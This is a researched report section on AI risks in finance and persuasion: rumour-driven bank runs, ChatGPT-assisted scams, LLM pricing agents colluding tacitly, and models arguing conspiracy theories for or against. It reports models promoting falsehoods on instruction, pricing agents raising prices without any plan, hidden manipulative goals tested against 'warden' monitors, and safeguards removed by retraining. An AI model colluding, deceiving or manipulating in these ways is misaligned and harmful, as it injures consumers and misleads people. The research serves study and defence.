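In February 2025, the UK research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of how AI-made rumours might start a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to. They showed people in the UK AI-made content, such as news stories claiming that customers' money was unsafe. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), they estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million of deposits.

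Tech Monitor reports that, of 500 people surveyed, 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing the content, and 27.2 per cent said somewhat likely. The researchers projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead to at least 405 withdrawals. At an average balance of £8,267, 405 withdrawals would total about £3.3 million. Allowing for people who share the story raised the estimate to £10.7 million.

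The projection assumes that about 40 per cent of advertisements lead to a withdrawal, which is more than the share of people who said they were extremely likely to act. Outside a survey, most people scroll past an advertisement. Suppose one person in 100 reads the story, and one in ten of the readers who would call themselves extremely likely to move their money does so. Then 1,000 advertisements would lead to about a third of a withdrawal, or around £2,800. Both rates are guesses, but they show that different assumptions can shrink the estimate more than a thousandfold.

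Saying one would move money is also much easier than doing it. A real customer has to choose another bank, and may first look at the news, ask a friend or read the bank's denial. The reported percentages have no control group, so they don't show how many people would have said the same after reading a true but worrying story, or no story at all. Deposit insurance gives most customers another reason to wait. The average balance in the calculation was less than a tenth of the £85,000 per person that UK insurance then protected.

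The speed of modern withdrawals is the best argument for taking the risk seriously. In 2023, depositors took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours. However, that bank had real losses, and most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full. The UK researchers also cite First Republic Bank, which failed the same year, as a case in which networks of automated accounts sped up a bank's collapse. Any such effect is hard to separate from the fear that Silicon Valley Bank's failure had already caused.

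*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the UK study as evidence of a hazard because no run had occurred. The most likely victim of an AI-generated rumour would be a bank that already had problems and many large, uninsured depositors. A rumour about such a bank might also be partly true.

### Buyers and fraud victims

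Persuading people individually doesn't require a crowd to react. The donation experiment described earlier showed that a conversation with an AI can influence what people do with their money, but the sums were too small to show whether a chatbot could persuade someone to buy an unsuitable pension.

A company that wanted its chatbot to favour certain products would have one advantage over a company with a political aim. Chatbot users seldom bring up politics, but people who ask which car or mattress to buy already expect a recommendation with reasons.

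The documented harm comes from fraud. OpenAI's February 2026 report divides a typical scam into a "ping" to make contact, a "zing" to stir up emotion and a "sting" to take the money. It describes two operations, both very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT at every stage.

The operation OpenAI calls "Date Bait" targeted young men in Indonesia. It advertised a fake dating service to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman they preferred and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT took over, alongside automated replies. A "mentor" pressed each target to complete "missions" that required increasingly large payments, such as a hotel deposit. In the final step, which they called the "kill", the scammers invented a fee for the largest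 sum they thought they could get, and blocked the victim once he had paid.

The "False Witness" operation targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the losses, and used ChatGPT to make a fake bar association membership card and attorney registration records. They told victims that no payment was due until the money was recovered, then demanded a 15 per cent "service fee" in advance. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, sometimes also asking it to make a reply sound like a lawyer's.

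OpenAI judged that "Date Bait" was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Workers may exaggerate to their managers, and the operation used ChatGPT to write daily reports on how much it expected to take from each victim. The evidence that the scams existed is much better than the evidence of their size. The FBI and at least one of the law firms that the "False Witness" scammers impersonated had issued public warnings about that scam.

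OpenAI thinks that the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded to "Date Bait", and AI does not seem to have been the main reason. In Portugal, scammers also used YouTube advertisements to spread fake videos of the prime minister and television presenters promoting an investment scheme, according to *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used in Financial Scam in Portugal* (2026). The scammers used the faces of trusted people, much as the earlier market hoaxers had used the name of a news agency.

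Fraud can pay at a success rate that would be useless to a political campaign. A scammer's profit per conversation is:

profit = share of people defrauded × average loss − cost of a conversation

In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, it cost $3.68 to get one person to talk to a political chatbot through an unpaid Meta advertisement. At that price, a scammer who takes $1,000 from each victim covers the cost with one victim in about 270 conversations. If 1 per cent of people fall for the scam, the profit is $6.32 per conversation.

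This calculation leaves out wages, which matter a great deal when a scam takes weeks of friendly messages. AI can reduce that cost by translating, drafting and handling the first contact. But "Date Bait" still had departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, so its operators evidently did not trust AI to run the whole scam.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

In the scams, people used AI to cheat, but AI agents may also harm customers without being told to. Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes as above-competitive outcomes that algorithms produce without a human plan to collude.

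In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw its costs, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It could not communicate with its rival and did not know that the rival was an AI. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

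A formula decided how much each firm sold. In the simplest version, where each item costs the firm 1 to supply, the first firm's sales are:

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁) ÷ 0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁) ÷ 0.25) + e^((2 − p₂) ÷ 0.25) + 1)

p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. A firm that lowers its price wins some of these customers and some of its rival's. Profit is sales multiplied by (price − 1), which gives the following results for one round.

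| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The competitive price is 1.47, because neither firm can then gain by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Two separate firms would also like to charge 1.92, but each could then gain about 7 by undercutting the other. If the rival responded by returning to the competitive price, the firm that undercut it would lose about 11 in every later round. High prices can therefore last if each firm expects retaliation for a price cut. Human cartels usually coordinate their prices by talking, and competition authorities look for evidence of that communication.

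The agents reached high prices without talking. Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each of two sets of instructions and measured prices over the last 50 rounds. Both sets led to prices and profits above the competitive level. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The other pointed out that the cheaper firm usually sells more, and led to lower prices. Agents given the first set also stated this when the researchers asked them, so the extra words seem to have changed the agents' focus rather than given them new information.

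To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined 88,419 sentences from the agents' written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset old sessions to an earlier round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The agent set a substantially higher price than before, which is good evidence that the written concern affects the price. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds, a pattern consistent with retaliation. Other reasons probably contributed too, since so few sentences mention price wars.

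The newer version of the paper also reports high prices with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than the older GPT-4, and in sessions with random noise, unequal demand or two different kinds of pricing agent. Agents bidding in auctions behaved similarly. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a different simulated market, in which agents chose how much of several products to supply. The agents divided the products between them without instructions to do so, which left each firm with less competition in its own part of the market.

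All of these markets are artificial. In a real one, a new firm could enter and undercut both agents, customers could start to shop around, and a manager might overrule a price that looked too high. It is also hard to predict how a company's own agent would behave, because a few words in the instructions can strongly influence it.

Companies are nevertheless starting to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted it. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups, the gap between prices and costs, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That result is compatible with collusion, but a firm could also raise its markup by learning what its customers will pay, without regard to its rivals.

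### Simulated traders

The evidence on trading agents comes from an older kind of AI. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), as summarised by Fish and colleagues, simulated speculators that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The speculators sustained profits above the competitive level.

Speculators face a temptation similar to the one in the pricing experiment. A speculator who knows that a share is underpriced can profit by buying it, but if several such speculators buy heavily, they push the price up and remove the opportunity. If they all hold back, the price stays too low for longer and each can earn more, at the expense of the investors who sell to them.

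Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited this research as a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that language models would trade in the same way. Economists doubted that such collusion would appear in practice, partly because Q-learning agents need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models need no special training to set prices, so the objection about training applies less to them.

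### What financial authorities fear

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, warned that malicious actors could use generative AI to spread disinformation that causes sudden market crashes or bank runs. But according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*, the FSB identified other AI risks as the main vulnerabilities, including banks' dependence on the same few technology suppliers, cyberattacks, and the tendency of markets to move together, which could increase if many firms follow similar models.

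The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had little data to base such warnings on. The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025) reports that the FSB described regulators as at an "early stage" in tracking the risks. The FSB (2025) therefore proposed indicators that authorities could use to monitor how far financial firms rely on AI.

The concern had grown by August 2026, when Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and also chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), he discussed the most advanced AI models together with economic weakness and growing leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) adds that US and Canadian regulators had also described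 AI as a threat to stability, and lists cyber vulnerabilities and high share prices among the reasons.

The Financial Stability Board (2026) was particularly worried in June that simultaneous shocks could set off several vulnerabilities. The two American hoaxes fit this attention to existing weaknesses. The Pentagon image moved a fairly calm market by 0.3 per cent. The tariff rumour moved the same index by more than 7 per cent, when investors had been losing money for days and were desperate for good news. The stories were very different, so investors' mood can't explain the whole gap, but a manipulator would probably gain more from choosing the right day than from using a better model.

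### What limits manipulation

Other traders provide the fastest correction. Anyone who recognises that a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, a form of arbitrage that pushes the price back. This works well when the facts are easy to check, as they were in the Pentagon case. The tariff rumour was much harder to bet against, because only the White House could settle it and a pause was plausible. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, so a trader who had kept betting against the rumour could have lost heavily.

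Trading halts would not have stopped either hoax. Market-wide halts in US stocks begin only when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent from the previous day's close. The Pentagon dip was far too small, and the tariff rumour raised prices. Halts are more useful in a panic, when they give people time to find out whether a story is true.

Identity checks work best where the profit has to pass through a regulated account. Woolcott used false names with Touchstone, but he had bought his shares in his own and his family's names, and transaction records helped the FCA find him. Scammers can avoid some of these checks. The "False Witness" operators asked for cryptocurrency, and "Date Bait" took payments through digital wallets as well as banks.

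Surveillance is often slow. Sun published his soda ash articles in November 2023, and the regulator announced his penalty in August 2026. The cases that reach the public may also be the clumsiest, so their small profits don't rule out larger ones in undetected cases. Banks could act faster by monitoring social media and withdrawals together, as the UK researchers recommend. The payments company Revolut said it already monitors for threats in real time and considers an industry-wide run unlikely but possible.

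Pricing agents are harder to police with the usual methods, because there may be no message in which anyone agrees to raise prices. But investigators can rerun an AI agent's decision under slightly different conditions, which they can't do with a manager's. Fish and colleagues used this method to show that worries about price wars raised prices, and a company could test its own agent in the same way before using it. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice has told companies that they need to understand how their pricing technology works, and that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

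## Testing and limiting capabilities that also have good uses

A developer could prevent much of the misuse described so far by training its models never to argue for anything, but the models could then no longer talk people out of conspiracy theories, which is one of the best-tested beneficial uses of persuasive AI.

### Debunking by conversation

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A model condensed each theory into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then read the participant's reasons and tried to change their mind over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The researchers told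 all participants they were talking to an AI.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both reductions were about a fifth of the starting level. The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and detected no fading. The effect was much more durable than that of the political conversations described earlier, perhaps because someone who has learned why a piece of evidence is wrong has little reason to believe it again.

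The exact figures need some caution. In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued a formal warning to readers. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent and still present after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments, so the main finding looks sound.

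Similar conversations have weakened beliefs closely tied to politics and prejudice. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced confidence in these claims, most of all among the strongest believers, and appeals to the participants' values worked no better than information alone. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) reports that such conversations reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories in an experiment with 1,224 people. *Just the facts* reports a test of eight variants of the dialogue on 1,297 people, in which the effect held for most variants.

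Debunking is harder just after an event, when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the dialogues within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points in each case compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

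The researchers also tested whether the debunking dialogues affected beliefs about later events. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had been through the dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan.

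### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to talk with a model that argued either for the theory or against it.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed with further training. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it, but the difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to, so its safeguards made almost no difference.

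Debunking had two advantages. In the first experiment, it moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7 per cent that far. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to publish it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, although nobody in the experiment published anything.

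These experiments had no neutral control group, and the participants started near the middle of the scale. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a model could convert a firm sceptic.

### Willingness and success

Developers can test for harmful persuasion by checking whether a model will attempt it, whether it succeeds with people, or whether it succeeds according to another model.

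Checking whether a model tries to persuade takes the least work of the options. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a model to judge whether the persuader's first substantial message argued for the assigned side. In their fourth experiment, they applied this check to four newer models that had explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | Tried to | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
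|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and people believed the theory less afterwards. Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, though its lead over Grok was within the margin of error. Counting false claims would therefore be a poor way to find the most persuasive model.

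A trial with people is the most direct test of success, but trials are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as trying to talk people out of their savings. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had to tell participants when the model had misled them and correct its false claims. For these reasons, developers often use another model as the target, the judge or both.

### Nine tests that disagree

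Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine published tests of this automated kind on the same 15 models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (October 2026). In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist who asks a simulated target for money. In a third, it must get another model to say a secret word without noticing.

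The researchers compared how the tests ranked the models, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests. If one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, every d is 1, so ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 60 = 0.6. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The average correlation between the eight tests that gave stable results was only 0.25. The smallest models did poorly on most tests. Among the five most advanced models, which matter most to regulators, the average correlation was 0.00, though five models are too few for a precise estimate. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

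Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation. It refused to play the secret-word game at all, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation to 0.34.

A model can also decline without saying so. One test asks for a paragraph supporting a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced the target 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A rough formula shows how the score hides this:

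score = share of attempts made × success when attempting

GPT-5.6 Sol's score would be 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33 per cent. A model that tried 88 per cent of the time and had the median success rate would score about 55 per cent. The second model looks more dangerous, but anyone who got round GPT-5.6 Sol's reluctance would have the better persuader. (The 91 per cent may be somewhat flattering if the model agreed to argue mainly for the more believable claims.)

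Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk being tested and reporting refusals separately from success. Developers could go further by testing a model before its final safety training, when it seldom refuses. The results would still depend on how well a simulated target represents a person. Seven of the nine tests used the same fairly weak model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the target.

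### The Shanghai tests

The February 2026 version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested ten models on simulated targets in two settings. In the attitude test, the model's task was to reverse a simulated voter's opinion, and any movement in the intended direction counted as success. In the voting test, its task was to manipulate how other models voted.

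| Model | Success in attitude test | Success in voting test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 82.2% | 94.4% |

Doubao came last in one test and first in the other, and the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.1. That figure depends on the measure used in the attitude test, and rises to 0.47 if the test ranks models by the average size of the shift.

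Success rates near 99 per cent are probably due more to how easily the targets are swayed than to the persuaders' skill. The laboratory attributes the results to models' tendency to comply, because their training rewards them for pleasing users. It then trained two small models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour to which GPT-4o had added reasoning. The training cut the average shift in the smaller model's opinion by 62 per cent, from 3.56 to 1.34, without harming its general abilities. This could protect AI agents that negotiate or buy things on someone's behalf, but it does not protect people reading persuasive messages.

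### Company frameworks and European law

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they look for and the precautions each would trigger. OpenAI's framework originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Under that version, a new model could be far more persuasive than the last without triggering the framework's precautions.

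Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The framework defines the threshold in words rather than as a score, so the company must judge whether a test result meets it. The weak agreement between tests makes this difficult. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not match their current practice.

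European rules apply to both the use of AI systems and the development of the largest models. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, including those due to age, disability and poverty. A chatbot would probably break the ban if it invented a deadline to make a confused pensioner sign away her savings, but probably not if it openly gave a voter 30 mostly accurate reasons to support a candidate.

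The Act also requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers who sign it must assess harmful manipulation, among other risks. The researchers advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used and how it scored refusals, because a developer could choose a test on which its model does badly.

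### Controls on the model

Refusals and accuracy training take effect when someone tries to get a message from a model. GPT-5.2 shows that a model can refuse to promote conspiracy theories and still debunk them, so this kind of refusal preserves the beneficial use. This approach works because most of the theories were plainly false. It does not help with a policy such as universal basic income, where both sides have a legitimate case, and it does not cover the ranking of ready-made messages.

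In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking remained about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

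The remaining 4.6 points came partly from paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A model can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens without saying that nothing connects them to the theory under discussion. Fact-checkers who examine each sentence will find little to correct. The accuracy rule was also only an instruction, which a malicious operator would omit. Developers would have to build it into the model through training, but training that makes models more persuasive has tended to make them less accurate.

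Companies ban accounts after they notice misuse. Bans have almost no effect on honest users, but a banned operator can move to another company's model, as some have done.

All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, private. Once a company releases them, anyone can run a copy without supervision and train away its refusals. The Shanghai results suggest that a model with released weights need not be less persuasive than one without. Seed-OSS-36B, which is free to download and small by current standards, scored 91.7 per cent in the voting test, well above GPT-5.2.

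Small models can also improve with specialised training, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama described earlier did with the help of a reward model. Such a model may fall outside the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7 × 10²³ calculations, or a fourteenth of the threshold.

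### Protection for the audience

Other safeguards work regardless of which model wrote the message. Social media platforms can require a phone number or identity document to open an account, which limits how many fake accounts one operator can run and makes it harder to create a false impression of consensus. This requirement would not stop a real person with 600,000 followers from repeating a false story, and it could expose dissidents who have good reason to stay anonymous.

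Labels telling people that they are dealing with an AI seem to do little to reduce persuasion. The conspiracy believers in the 2024 study changed their minds even though they knew their partner was an AI, and *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with 955 people, belief also fell when participants thought the AI was human. The earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues also found no significant difference. Labels still give people information they may want, such as that an apparently devoted new friend is a program, but covert operators have no reason to use them.

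A second model could instead warn people during the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such a "warden" with 120 people, who each made four decisions with help from an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate, choose an investment with high fees or give the AI access to all their files. The warden read the conversation and could send the person private advice, but it could not block anything. Software randomly assigned whether each participant had a warden.

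People made the choice the AI favoured 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The reduction was largest for investments, at 45 percentage points, while the 19-point reduction for hiring was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The overall 35-point difference is a fair estimate of the warden's effect, but the 65.4 per cent does not measure manipulation, because some people would have made the same choice anyway.

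The warden also gave bad advice, and when the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. Whether the warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If a share m of conversations is manipulative, then in every 100 conversations the warden prevents 35m bad decisions and causes 8.6 × (1 − m). The two are equal when m is 8.6 ÷ 43.6, or about 20 per cent. If being manipulated does ten times as much damage as being overcautious, the benefit and harm are equal when m is about 2.4 per cent.

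This would favour using a warden in risky situations, such as when a stranger offers investment advice, but not for recipes. The calculation may be a little harsh, because some of the overcautious users found sensible compromises, such as sharing one file instead of a whole folder.

A warden can help even if it is less capable than the model it monitors. In simulations with AI targets, manipulative models succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the manipulator. A small warden could run on a person's own device, which would protect their privacy and mean they didn't have to rely on the company behind the chatbot. But the simulations are only a rough guide, since Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single AI target predicted people's decisions well. A warden also can't help with messages it doesn't receive,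 or with users who ignore it.

Correction can help after people have been deceived. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a second conversation exposed the model's falsehoods and lowered belief by 19.2 points, which left people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. However, the correction came immediately and from researchers who admitted the deception, while people deceived outside an experiment may never learn that they were misled.

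### Forecasting and cascades go largely untested

Safety testing has concentrated on persuasion and given little attention to AI's ability to predict responses or model cascades. The Shanghai framework covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, self-replication and collusion between agents, but not response prediction or cascade modelling. As of April 2026, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) list of research on human influence covered persuasion, chatbots as a source of information for voters, and whether AI should behave like a person.

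Academic researchers have measured how accurately models forecast, but accuracy does not show how much a model would help someone with harmful aims. The work by Ashokkumar and colleagues on ranking anti-vaccine posts comes closest to testing that help. Developers could build on it by asking people, with or without a model, to pick the most damaging posts from a set whose effects earlier experiments measured. They would not need to expose a new audience to the posts to find out how damaging each one is.

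A test of cascade modelling could have a model choose ten accounts from which to start a rumour in a simulated network, then compare how far the rumour spreads with how far it spreads from the ten best-connected accounts. If the model did no better, it would add little to what a propagandist could already do. If it did much better, refusing all such requests would also deny help to regulators deciding where to place a correction. A company might do better to limit the tool to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, at least for models that stay on its own computers.
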